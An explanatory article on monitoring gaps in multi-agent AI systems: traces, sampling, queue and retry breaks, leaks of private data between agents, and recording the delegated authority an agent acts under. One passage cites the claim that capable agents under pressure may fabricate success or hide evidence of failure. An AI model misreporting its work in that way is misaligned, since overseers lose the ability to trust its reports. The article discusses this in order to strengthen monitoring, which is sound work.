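# Monitoring gaps in multi-agent AI systems: traces, combined metrics and knowing which agent did what

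## What logs, traces and metrics record when several agents work together

Monitoring a multi-agent AI system means recording what several language-model agents do while they share a task, and using those records to find out whether the work went well and, if not, why. Operators mostly do this with logs, traces and metrics, which engineers built for web services. These tools work fairly well for delays and crashes, but badly when an agent finishes without any technical fault, gets the answer wrong and passes it on.

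### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, with its own instructions and context (the text available to the model at each step). *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent in engineering terms as a program that runs in a loop. On each pass, the model chooses the next action, and the surrounding code carries it out and adds the result to the context. Nobody can know in advance how many passes a task will take.

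A multi-agent system has several agents that pass work, messages or shared data to one another. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such system, in which a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents in parallel, and combines their findings. With the Claude 4 models of the time, it beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. However, multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

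A handoff is the passing of a task, message or result from one agent to another, usually with far less information than the sender had. In a customer-support example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, an order-lookup agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100. The summary is short by design, to keep irrelevant detail out of the main agent's context, but the main agent then has no way to check it against the history.

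A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs, whether or not they work on the same task. A shop that uses four agents for each refund and handles a hundred refunds at a time has a fleet of four hundred agents.

### Four kinds of record

The most widely used definitions come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for logs, traces and metrics. Its *Observability primer* defines a log as a time-stamped message from a component. Each log records what happened at one place and one moment. Log lines usually lack context, such as where the call came from, so when several agents write logs, it is hard to tell which lines belong to the same request.

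A span records one operation, including its start and end times and the parent operation that started it. An engineer can use it to see how long the operation took and whether it ended in an error. A trace is the linked set of spans for one request, and shows the request's path through the system. A metric is a number computed over many events, such as an error rate or a 95th percentile of response times. Metrics describe the service as a whole but leave out the details of individual cases.

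All this data comes from instrumentation, the code or external probe that produces logs, spans and metrics. Whatever the instrumentation leaves out is gone.

### From web search to OpenTelemetry

Modern tracing draws heavily on Dapper, which Google had been running for more than two years when Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) described it in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*. Their motivating example was a web search. A front-end server sends the query to many hundreds of index servers, and also to systems that check spelling, choose advertisements or look for images and news. Thousands of machines may take part. If the results page comes back late, an engineer who has only the total time has little idea which service to look at, since a different team built each one and the set of services changes from week to week.

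Dapper used explicit labels to reconstruct the path, though it is also possible to infer statistically from the times of all messages which ones belong together. Each traced request gets a trace ID, and each operation within it gets a span ID and records that of its parent. The IDs travel with every call between servers. Engineers call this context propagation, and with agents it can break in several ways. A program can later use the IDs to rebuild the tree, starting at the root span, which has no parent. Google could do this with little effort because nearly all its programs communicated through the same library. The core instrumentation took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++, and most application developers never had to work on it.

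Dapper stored the names of calls but left out their contents for privacy and security reasons. It also recorded only a sample of requests, because tracing every request made Google's web search cluster 16.3% slower on average, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect on speed.

Other companies also built tracing systems, but their formats were incompatible. According to OpenTelemetry's own history, traces, logs and metrics were also separate, with no easy way to match a log line to a trace. Two standardisation projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. Ben Sigelman, who co-wrote the Dapper paper, was one of its co-creators. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, gave it "graduated" status in May 2026, meaning it is considered ready for wide production use. The project has more than 12,000 contributors from over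 2,800 companies, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026).

OpenTelemetry's data model is still recognisably based on Dapper's, but the project has added a vocabulary for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define operations such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and fields for an agent's ID, name and version. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development", and had no official release as of 21 August.

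### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer buys a lamp for $120 and a shade for $60 as order 7731. One morning the shop cancels the shade and refunds the $60. That afternoon the customer asks for a refund on the lamp, which should be $120.

An orchestrator handles the request with three other agents. The records agent looks up the order. Its tool can query either the live database or last night's copy, and the agent picks the copy, which still lists the order at $180. It sends the orchestrator a one-line summary. The policy agent finds that the customer is within the return period and can have a full refund. The payments agent is told to refund the order in full and pays $180.

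In the trace and logs below, all seven spans share one trace ID, and the third column gives times in seconds from the start of the request.

| Span (ID) | Parent | Time | Status | Log line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent orchestrator` (1) | none | 0.0–9.6 | Unset | 14:02:10 refund request, order 7731 |
| `invoke_agent records` (2) | 1 | 0.9–3.4 | Unset | 14:02:13 order summary returned |
| `execute_tool get_order` (3) | 2 | 1.7–1.8 | Unset | 14:02:11 get_order 7731: 200 OK |
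| `invoke_agent policy` (4) | 1 | 3.9–6.0 | Unset | 14:02:16 eligible, full refund |
| `execute_tool find_rule` (5) | 4 | 4.6–4.7 | Unset | 14:02:14 find_rule returns: 200 OK |
| `invoke_agent payments` (6) | 1 | 6.5–9.0 | Unset | 14:02:19 refund paid |
| `execute_tool pay_refund` (7) | 6 | 7.7–8.3 | Unset | 14:02:18 pay_refund 180.00: 200 OK |

Every entry is true, since the lookup did return order 7731, the policy does allow a full refund, and the $180 payment did go through. Although the shop is $60 short, the request adds nothing to the error rate and its response time is normal.

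### Errors that nobody signals

"Unset" in the table is the default status in OpenTelemetry's *Traces* and means that the operation completed without an error, not that data is missing. "Error" is for cases such as a server that answers with HTTP code 500. This suits software whose failures mostly produce timeouts, exceptions and refused connections. None of these happened in the refund. `get_order` ran, found a record and returned it.

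Ordinary software can fail silently too. The OpenTelemetry primer gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. Checks are harder to write for agents. A developer who knows what a function should return can test for it, but an agent's output is largely free text, and whether it is right often depends on facts outside the call. A check on the answer's format would not have caught the refund error, because 180.00 is a valid amount.

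Steinder and Franke write that programs and services report their status faithfully, whereas sufficiently capable agents under pressure may fabricate success or suppress evidence of failure. No agent in the refund did that, but the possibility is a reason to trust the payment tool's log line, which ordinary code wrote, more than the payments agent's own "refund paid".

An engineer who suspected that the order summary was wrong might not be able to read it. The OpenTelemetry conventions make an agent's input messages an opt-in field, so default traces omit them, much as Dapper's traces omitted the contents of calls. There is good reason to leave them out, since customers' messages are full of personal data. But while engineers mostly didn't need the contents to find a slow server in a web service, they do need them to find an agent's mistake, because the mistake is in the contents.

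### One parent for each call

Each span has one parent, which Sigelman and colleagues knew would sometimes mislead. If a program saves up several requests and writes them to disk together, only one of them appears responsible for the whole operation. They treated this as a minor limitation, which it was for their purposes.

The payment in the example depended on the records agent's summary and the policy agent's verdict. In the trace tree, though, the payments agent's parent is the orchestrator, because the orchestrator made the call, and the records agent appears as a sibling with no other connection to the payment. Because the tree records only which agent called which, it doesn't show how the error travelled with the information.

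Span links in the OpenTelemetry standard are a partial remedy. They let one span point to others that helped cause it, but they are optional, so a developer has to decide to add them. It is not obvious which links an orchestrator's span should get, because everything the other agents return goes into one context, and the trace cannot show which parts of it affected the next step.

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) address the gap more directly in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. Their tool, llmmas-otel, records the sending and receiving of each message as separate spans, with the source agent, the target agent, a message ID and a short preview of the text. With these spans, the engineer at the shop could find the message that carried the $180 figure to the orchestrator, but would still have to check the live database to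 find out that the figure was wrong.

### Components that repeat themselves

Sigelman and colleagues justified Dapper's sampling by reasoning that, in a busy service, any execution pattern worth noticing will occur thousands of times, so a small sample will catch it. The refund error, however, occurs only when an order has changed since last night and an agent happens to pick the copy. That may happen a few times a day, in a different form each time, and a sample of one in 1,024 would probably miss every case.

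Tracing allows for some unpredictability. Google kept Dapper running at all times because odd behaviour is hard to reproduce. But in a web service, most of the variation comes from queues, load and network delays between components, and each component on its own gives the same output for the same input. Steinder and Franke point out that debugging relies on this consistency, since an engineer can replay a failure and watch it happen again. Agents lack this consistency. Anthropic found that its research agents behaved differently from run to run even with identical prompts.

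The same problem makes it hard to compare two traces. Seyedghorban and colleagues inserted a one-second delay into multi-agent programming tasks and measured the effect on total run time, using 30 tasks with five runs of each per condition. In a minimal two-agent system, delaying one model call made the run 1.05 seconds longer on average, about as expected. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents with different roles design, write and test software, runs with the same delay took a mean of 48 seconds longer and a median of 14. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through later steps, which may explain part of it. But a pause does not change the text that any agent reads, and the wide gap between mean and median suggests that much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs. Because the components are not deterministic, the comparison cannot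 isolate the effect of the delay, at least with five runs per task.

Traces are still useful for agents. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the developers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they had full tracing in production. A trace narrows the search for a cause to a few steps that a person can examine, but someone has to notice first that the result is wrong.

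### Who acted, on whose authority, and whose act caused the loss

Suppose the shop does notice the missing $60. The table shows that the payments agent paid the money at 14:02:18. If the shop runs forty copies of that agent, staff can tell which copy paid only if the span also records the copy's ID.

They may ask who authorized the agent to pay, which the table doesn't record. The customer asked for the refund, the orchestrator gave the instruction, the payment provider accepted the shop's key, and perhaps a manager had set a limit for automatic refunds months earlier. Setting that limit would be a delegation, a lasting grant of authority to an agent, and the trace would not include it. The parent field shows that the orchestrator called the payments agent, but not whether the orchestrator had the right to order a $180 payment.

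They may instead ask whose act caused the loss. The record shows that the payments agent made the payment, but that agent did what its instructions required with the information it had. The records agent picked the old copy, the orchestrator accepted a summary without a date, and a developer had given the lookup tool access to last night's data. A natural test is to change one act and see whether the outcome changes. Either a lookup in the live database or a check by the payments agent of the order's current balance before paying would have led to a refund of $120.

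## How the links between agents go missing from a trace

An engineer can follow the $180 figure through the refund only if all seven spans carry the same trace ID. If the ID never reaches the payments agent, that agent still produces two correct spans, but they end up in a separate trace.

### How a trace ID travels

Many tracing tools pass the ID along in a format called W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. If the shop's agents run on separate servers, it works like this:

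1. The customer's request reaches the orchestrator without any trace information. The orchestrator's instrumentation therefore generates a random trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits and a span ID of 16.
2. When the orchestrator calls the records agent, the instrumentation adds a header to the request, such as `traceparent: 00-5d0f3a91c27e4b68a1f4e09b7733c2d8-91b6e2f0470ad35c-01`. The four parts are the format's version, the trace ID, the ID of the calling span, and a set of flags. Here the final `01` means that the caller is keeping its record of this trace.
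3. The records agent's instrumentation reads the header and opens a span with the same trace ID, a new span ID, and the orchestrator's span as its parent.
4. When the records agent calls `get_order`, its instrumentation writes a new header with the same trace ID and the records agent's own span ID.

The code around the language model writes and reads the header, which never enters the model's context. Agents that run inside one program don't need a header, because the code can keep the IDs in memory. OpenTelemetry recommends the label `CLIENT` for calls to agents that run elsewhere and allows `INTERNAL` for agents in the same process.

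Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. MCP defines how the two sides communicate but, as Steinder and Franke point out, not how to make execution observable. OpenTelemetry has drafted separate conventions for carrying W3C Trace Context across an MCP connection, but Wang warns that MCP implementations don't necessarily follow them yet.

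A lost span is easier to notice than a lost header. If the monitoring system loses the records agent's span, the `get_order` span still points to a missing parent, so an engineer can see the gap. If the header is lost, the next agent's instrumentation treats the call as a new request and starts a new trace, which leaves two traces that both look complete.

### Queues and retries

A queue holds messages until a program is ready to process them. The orchestrator's request ends as soon as the queue accepts the message, and the payments agent collects it later over a different connection. The trace continues only if the message itself carries the header. Some queue libraries copy the header in automatically, and others leave it to the developer.

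Suppose the shop puts its refunds in a queue and nobody copies the header. The refund for order 7731 then produces these two traces:

| Trace | Span (ID) | Parent | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `invoke_agent orchestrator` (1) | none | 14:02:10 |
| A | `invoke_agent records` (2) | 1 | 14:02:10 |
| A | `execute_tool get_order` (3) | 2 | 14:02:11 |
| A | `invoke_agent policy` (4) | 1 | 14:02:13 |
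| A | `execute_tool find_rule` (5) | 4 | 14:02:14 |
| B | `invoke_agent payments` (6) | none | 14:31:05 |
| B | `execute_tool pay_refund` (7) | 6 | 14:31:06 |

Trace A shows an approved refund but no payment, and trace B shows a payment with no visible reason. The payment tool's log line gives the amount, 180.00, but no order number. An engineer could search for $180 refunds that the shop approved that afternoon, but with a hundred refunds in progress, several might match. Logging the order number in both traces would solve this particular problem, provided the developer thought of it beforehand.

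Copying the header isn't enough if the payments agent takes ten refunds from the queue and handles them in one run. The span for that run can have only one parent, so nine of the ten requests lose their connection to it unless a developer adds span links. Dapper has the same problem with grouped disk writes.

A retry can look like a separate planned step in a trace. Suppose the payments agent pays the $180, but the orchestrator's request times out before the reply arrives. The orchestrator tries again, and the customer gets the money twice. If the library that sends requests does the retrying, it may send the same header both times, so the two payments look like two planned steps under one parent. If the orchestrator's model decides to try again on its next pass, the second call gets an ordinary span, with nothing to mark it as a repeat. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of fields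 for generative AI, has no field for the attempt number.

### Other companies and other monitoring tools

If the payments agent belongs to a payment company, the shop can send a trace header but can't make the company use it. The W3C standard allows a service to ignore an incoming trace ID and start a new trace, for example for security reasons. Even if the company keeps the ID, it will normally send its spans to its own monitoring system. The shop has one span for the whole call, which records how long the call took and whether it returned an error. If the company's agent consulted three other agents before paying, none of them appear in the shop's trace.

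Some operators route all model and tool traffic through a gateway, a server that can record every call in one place. Wang, writing for a company that sells one, says a gateway does not capture a complete agent trace. It records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses planning, retrieval and tool use that happen locally, as well as any calls that bypass it.

Links can also break inside a single company. An article on the developer site DZone describes an engineer investigating an outage with two monitoring tools that don't pass trace context between them. The engineer spends eight minutes working out whether a difference between timestamps is a time-zone problem or a real sequence of events. Agent systems often mix tools because some frameworks include instrumentation and others depend on outside tools, according to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*.

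Using OpenTelemetry everywhere doesn't guarantee consistent traces, because tools implement it differently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) ranks thirteen tools that produce OpenTelemetry data for AI applications. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, presents the ranking as a personal one. Two of the tools, Langfuse and OpenInference, replaced the standard field names with their own. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including token counts. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span as extra fields instead of giving each call its own span, which would reduce the refund trace from seven spans to four.

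None of these changes alters the trace ID, so the spans may still form a tree, but any search or chart that relies on the standard names fails. Groves notes that a mismatch produces zeros on a dashboard, with no error message. According to a post of 10 November in OpenTelemetry's *Posts in 2026* (2026), an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A zero beside one agent's name is therefore ambiguous until somebody checks that the agent's data is arriving.

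### Influence that involves no call

In the refund example, the error passed between processes that never called each other. A nightly job stored the order at $180, and the records agent read that copy the following afternoon. There was no request between them to put a header on. The same thing happens whenever agents share a notes file, a memory store or a code repository. A trace may show that one agent wrote to a file and another read it, but the two operations can easily belong to different traces, and a span for the read doesn't normally record which version the agent read.

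Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, studies what can go wrong when agents share data. Khan divides an agent's operation into three phases: it reads shared values, spends seconds or minutes generating a response, and then writes its results. Database theory has long dealt with programs that read and write the same data, but it assumes that the gap between reading and writing is short enough to lock the data or work from a fixed snapshot. With agents, the gap is long and the data usually stays unlocked.

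In Khan's example, a flight agent reads a trip date of 14 June from a shared record. While it drafts the booking, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the 14th. No component has failed, but the booking contradicts the current record. Khan calls this *stale generation*: one operation reads a value, another writes a different value to the same place, and the first commits its work anyway. To detect it from records, an engineer needs the values each agent read and wrote, and the order of those reads and writes, because the names and durations in an ordinary trace are not enough.

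The trip is invented, but Khan also reproduced a related real fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The project's own regression test triggered a lost update, in which one write silently erases another. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, the rate of stale generation was 1%, 35% or 100%, depending on the workload. Khan designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to be extreme, so these numbers show how much the rate depends on the way agents share data, not how common stale generation is in practice.

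Nobody seems to know how common stale generation is. Khan observes that current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data, and that published catalogues of multi-agent failures largely leave out this type. These gaps don't show that it is rare, because a search of traces that don't record reads and writes of shared data will find no cases, however often it happens.

Recording these dependencies can also prevent harm. Khan tested what happens when a supervisor agent withdraws a plan that other agents may already have used. There were 120 sessions with a withdrawn plan across three model families. The ordinary runtime let work based on those plans stand. A runtime that tracked which operations depended on which others prevented this in all 120 sessions, because it recorded, as the agents ran, the links that a call tree leaves out.

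### Sampling one agent at a time

When an operator samples the traces of several agents, the chance of keeping a complete run depends heavily on whether each agent decides separately what to keep. Suppose the operator wants to keep 10% of the data from a system of four agents. If each agent decides independently, the chance that all four keep their part of a given run is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the first agent decides for the whole trace and the others follow, the chance is 1 in 10.

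| Four agents, 10% sampling | Each agent decides alone | One decision per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent records kept | 10% | 10% |
| Runs with all four agents' records | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Runs with records from one particular pair of agents | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Runs with at least one agent's record | 34% | 10% |
| Average wait for a complete trace of an error that occurs three times a day | about 9 years | about 3 days |

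Both methods store the same number of agent records. Independent sampling leaves some trace of more runs, about a third of the total, though nearly all of those traces are fragments. Fragments are good enough for estimating how long the policy agent usually takes, but almost useless for finding out how a wrong figure got from the records agent to the payments agent.

The last part of the `traceparent` header contains a flag that indicates whether the caller is keeping the trace, largely so that the next agent's instrumentation can make the same choice. This works only if the header reaches the next agent. In the queue example it doesn't, so the payments agent starts a new trace and decides independently whether to keep it. The chance of having both halves of the refund then drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The same drop occurs if the agent receives the header but its monitoring tool ignores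 the flag.

A sampling decision made at the start of a trace can also use only what the system knows at that point. OpenTelemetry's agent conventions, in the version from before the June move, list the fields that instrumentation should supply early because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. The list doesn't include the agent's ID. The shop might want to keep every trace that includes a payment, but when the request arrives, the orchestrator hasn't yet decided whether to call the payments agent.

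The alternative is to hold all the spans until the trace is finished and then decide whether to keep it. Operators who do this typically keep slow traces, traces with errors and a random sample of the rest. The refund took a normal amount of time and its trace showed no error, so the trace would be kept only if it was picked for the random sample.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record about agents

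OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI describe the individual agent fairly well. They include its ID, name, version and a free-text description, as well as the model it requested and the tokens it used. There are also operation names for creating an agent and running a workflow. A conversation ID can link everything in one session, and a workflow name such as `customer_support_pipeline` can show which process the agent was part of.

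The list has no field for the sender of a message between agents, its recipient or its ID. The chat history, if the operator has chosen to record it, may not fill the gap, because each message has a role such as "user", "assistant" or "tool", and an instruction from the orchestrator to the payments agent could well appear as a message from a user. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, from a third-party open-source project, says the standard lacks handoffs and proposes a set of `gen_ai.agent.handoff` fields for them. It also says workflows are missing, but OpenTelemetry's own vocabulary now has a workflow operation.

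The agent's ID is also ambiguous. OpenTelemetry defines it as the agent's unique identifier but does not specify whether forty running copies of a payments agent count as one agent or forty. An operator who needs to tell the copies apart has to give each one its own ID or add another field.

The conversation ID could repair the broken refund trace, because trace A and trace B can share it. The monitoring company Honeycomb uses the ID to group an agent conversation that spans several traces. Its documentation requires the ID on every span in the conversation and tells customers to give each agent a unique name. But the ID still has to reach the payments agent. If the queue drops the trace header, a developer must make sure the message carries the conversation ID instead.

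Developers tend to standardise how they describe each call before they standardise how they record the relations between calls. The developers of Drupal, a web publishing system, had already agreed on how to record a call's provider, model and token count. But to find out which calls belonged together, each monitoring tool had to interpret undocumented prefixes in the tags, and none of the existing tools could read a new prefix that had gone into use. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* proposed using OpenTelemetry's conversation and agent IDs instead.

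The standard is still changing, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, on the project's main site, says the old page is no longer maintained there. OpenTelemetry had also advised that tools following version 1.36 or earlier keep producing the old format by default and offer the new one as an option. This avoids breaking existing dashboards, but traces from two agents in one system may use different field names for the same kind of call, even if both agents' tools follow the advice.

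### Tools that record the message itself

Research on agent logs has a similar bias towards the single agent. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. They compared sixteen approaches to logging and checked whether each captured communication, which they defined as messages between agents, handoffs, or exchanges across a protocol, but not local calls to models and tools. Their discussion names five that do. One of these, ProMCP, follows tool calls through MCP, so only four deal with links between agents.

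Wang and colleagues conclude that existing approaches record local activity extensively but interactions between agents less consistently. They explain that a record of an interaction must include who took part and how their actions were related, as well as what happened at each end. The sixteen approaches come mostly from research papers, so the proportion may differ among commercial products.

The four approaches preserve the links between agents in different ways. ReDel, a toolkit for agents that create other agents, records their messages and how the relationships between them change. A second approach records the sending and receiving agents alongside the history of the data, and a third passes along an identifier for the delegation under which an agent acts. The fourth is llmmas-otel, the tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues.

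When an agent sends a message, llmmas-otel can put the trace context inside it. When the other agent receives the message, the tool restores the context and records that the two events belong together. The shop's queue is missing this step. The tool also stores a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. An engineer can compare the fingerprints from both ends to see whether the text changed on the way, without storing the text itself. The developer has to mark the points in the program where agents start work and exchange messages, and unmarked handoffs don't appear in the trace.

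To validate the tool, Seyedghorban and colleagues tested a one-second delay to a message from a planning agent to a coding agent, as well as the delayed model call. The message delay lengthened the run by an average of 1.3 seconds in the small two-agent system, and by a mean of 59 seconds and a median of 6.6 seconds in ChatDev. The mean is higher than for the delayed model call but the median is lower, so the results don't show which kind of delay matters more.

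The tests show that llmmas-otel runs on an existing multi-agent system and lets researchers interfere at a chosen handoff. They cover only delays, although the tool can also drop or shorten messages, which would be closer to how agents lose information. They also don't measure whether the extra spans help engineers find the cause of a failure faster or more often.

### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

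Messages between agents may contain things that never appear in the final answer, including private data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. The record did not appear in the appointment confirmation the scheduling agent returned, so a check of the confirmation would have found nothing wrong.

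To measure how often agents expose sensitive data that a task doesn't need, researchers built 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario has a set of sensitive fields and a list of the few that the task requires. For instance, a scheduling agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The researchers ran the scenarios with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and checked the results for fields that the task didn't need. They searched using planted marker strings, pattern matching and a language model as judge.

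| Where unneeded private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, several agents | 68.9% |

Splitting the work among several agents made exposure more common across the whole system, but an operator who looked only at final outputs would conclude that it had improved privacy. El Yagoubi and colleagues state that checking only the output misses 41.7% of violations, which understates their result. The figure is 68.9% minus 27.2%, so it is the share of all runs that leaked internally but had a clean final output. As a share of the runs that leaked, it is about 61%.

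These rates use a strict definition, which counts a data field as leaked if one agent passes it to another that doesn't need it, even when both belong to the same operator and no outsider sees it. The rates measure unnecessary exposure more than actual harm. The models are about two years old, and in every test a coordinating agent handed work to others, so systems with newer models or a different structure may leak more or less. In these tests, messages between agents leaked at least as often as final outputs for all five models and in all four fields.

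One remedy is to record the messages and check them, but this creates another copy of the private data. El Yagoubi and colleagues count logs and monitoring data among the seven channels through which an agent system can leak data. Message IDs and hashes carry less risk, and they would have been enough to show that the scheduling agent sent something to the verification agent, but not that it was a medical record.

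## Which person's authority an agent's action was taken under

If the shop repairs its queue, all seven spans of the refund share one trace again, and an engineer can follow the request from the customer's message to the $180 payment. But the trace still doesn't show who gave the agents permission to pay.

### Two authorities in one trace

Suppose the shop's agents work under two standing permissions. The support manager lets them refund returned goods, up to $200 an order. The finance director lets them repay customers the shop overcharged during a pricing mistake in March. Each permission is a separate delegation. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out that a delegation persists independently of any single trace.

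Suppose a customer writes in to return a lamp and also mentions an overcharge from March. The orchestrator calls the payments agent twice, so the trace has two `pay_refund` spans under one root. The lamp refund falls under the support manager's authority, and the overcharge refund falls under the finance director's. The support manager's delegation also covers every other return that month, in hundreds of traces that are not causally connected.

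The finance director may later decide that the March permission was too broad and ask for a list of every payment made under it. The engineer can't produce that list by selecting whole traces, because this trace also includes a payment that wasn't made under the March permission. Its two payment spans have the same fields, so the engineer can't use them to tell which payment to exclude.

### Shared accounts and agents that create agents

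The payment provider's log might show which agent acted if each agent had its own account. But if all forty copies of the payments agent use one key, the log shows them as a single caller. A static key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. People also commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own user accounts. The log then shows an employee's name beside actions the employee may never have seen.

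Separate accounts help until agents create other agents. The orchestrator might create a temporary agent to clear a backlog of returns, and that agent might create two more. If they all use the orchestrator's key, an investigator can't tell from the log which one acted. Giving each agent its own key fixes that, but the log then shows an agent to which no person granted any authority. To trace its authority back to the support manager, the investigator needs a record of every grant along the way, including whether each new agent received the full $200 limit or a lower one.

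### The execution graph and the authority graph

Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, describe the problem with two graphs. In the execution graph, the points are events and the arrows run from cause to effect, as in a trace. In the authority graph, the points are delegations, and arrows run from each delegation to any further delegations that an agent created under it. A separate set of pairs (*d*, *e*) links the two graphs, each pair meaning that event *e* took place under delegation *d*. Ordinary telemetry records the execution graph but not these pairs.

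Mishra and Sharad prove that nobody can recover the pairs from telemetry that doesn't encode them:

1. Take any records with at least two events, and suppose that two delegations were in force.
2. Assign some of the events to the first delegation and the rest to the second.
3. Now choose a different split of the same events.
4. The recording process leaves out the delegation, so both splits produce exactly the same records. No method that has only the records can tell which split is true.

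They illustrate this with six events in which one agent works under two overlapping delegations and uses Drive (a file store), Slack (workplace chat) and Confluence (a company wiki).

| Event | Trace | Split by trace | Split by type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| 2. Reads Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 3. Reads a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
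| 4. Reads a Confluence page | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 5. Posts to Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
| 6. Writes a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |

In the first split, one person asked for the work in Drive and another asked for the work in Slack and Confluence. In the second, one person asked the agent to gather material and another asked it to publish. Both splits fit the records, but a different person is responsible for the new Drive file in each.

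Mishra and Sharad contrast the split by trace with a split by tool, in which Delegation 1 gets everything in Drive. In their example the two splits are the same, because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else, so the second split used here is a different one. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, which works for any two different splits. There are 62 ways to divide six events between two delegations so that each gets at least one.

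### Why a session identifier is not enough

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why putting a session or task identifier on every event fails to show whose authority an agent acted under. When several agents run in different programs, each program may open its own session, which splits one delegation into pieces. Retries can also split a delegation. Finally, a flat list of sessions can't represent a delegation that an agent created under another delegation, so a search for everything done under the support manager's authority would miss the temporary agents.

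In another example, an agent reads two documents, searches Slack, posts a draft there and writes a report, all within a short time. Each of the five actions has its own trace. An analyst would count one task when grouping the actions by time, two when grouping them by tool, and five when grouping them by trace.

A field called `delegation_id` would be closer to what the shop needs, and OpenTelemetry can carry such a field between programs. But if the field is free text, a faulty or malicious agent can enter the identifier of somebody else's delegation. The operator also needs rules about who may create an identifier, how a new delegation points to its parent, and what an empty field means.

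### How often guessing goes wrong

The proposition is close to true by definition, since nobody can read the delegation from records that leave it out. It is still useful because it shows that a better search of the same logs can't solve the problem in general, so somebody has to record the delegation when the agent acts.

However, the proof doesn't show that every split is equally likely. A $450 payment can't properly fall under the support manager's $200 limit, and a customer who bought nothing in March has no overcharge to reclaim. An investigator who knows such facts might guess right nearly every time. The proof doesn't show how often guesses fail in practice, so that has to be measured.

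Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents doing three kinds of task, with 3,000 runs of each. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace identifier. They tried to regroup each delegation's events by trace, by time window, and by a combination of trace, session, time, user, agent and tool. The table gives each method's recall, the share of a delegation's events that it found. Figures are for the median delegation, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

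| Task | Trace only | Time window | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading in several tools | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Agents that create other agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Trial and error with many retries | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

Traces alone did very badly on two of the tasks, where the median delegation was scattered over 35 and 55 unconnected pieces. The combination, which is meant to approximate what security analysts do now, seems to have missed almost nothing. (The paper's text is less favourable to it than the paper's own table, and gives it the 79% that the table gives to the time window.)

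But recall doesn't penalize a method for including events by mistake. An analyst who put every event in the company into one group would score 100%. Mishra and Sharad write that the methods lump overlapping delegations together, but they don't report precision, the share of the grouped events that belong there. Their results therefore don't show how often an analyst would blame the wrong person, which is the shop's main concern.

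In the simulation, each delegation in the task with agents that create other agents produced one connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence of the set-up. This task should otherwise have been the hardest test for traces. Their own method is guaranteed to score 100% on the actions it covers because it records the right answer as the agent acts. They also chose the settings as a stress test, so the figures provide little evidence about error rates in a real company.

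### Four requirements and a gateway

Mishra and Sharad set four requirements for records that can show everything an agent did under a given delegation:

1. Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier.
2. The records keep authority separate from cause and effect, so that one trace can contain several delegations and one delegation can cover several traces.
3. Each delegation that an agent creates under another points back to its parent, so that a search for the parent also finds its descendants.
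4. All tools use the same basic words for actions and resources. Otherwise an analyst has to translate each tool's log before comparing them.

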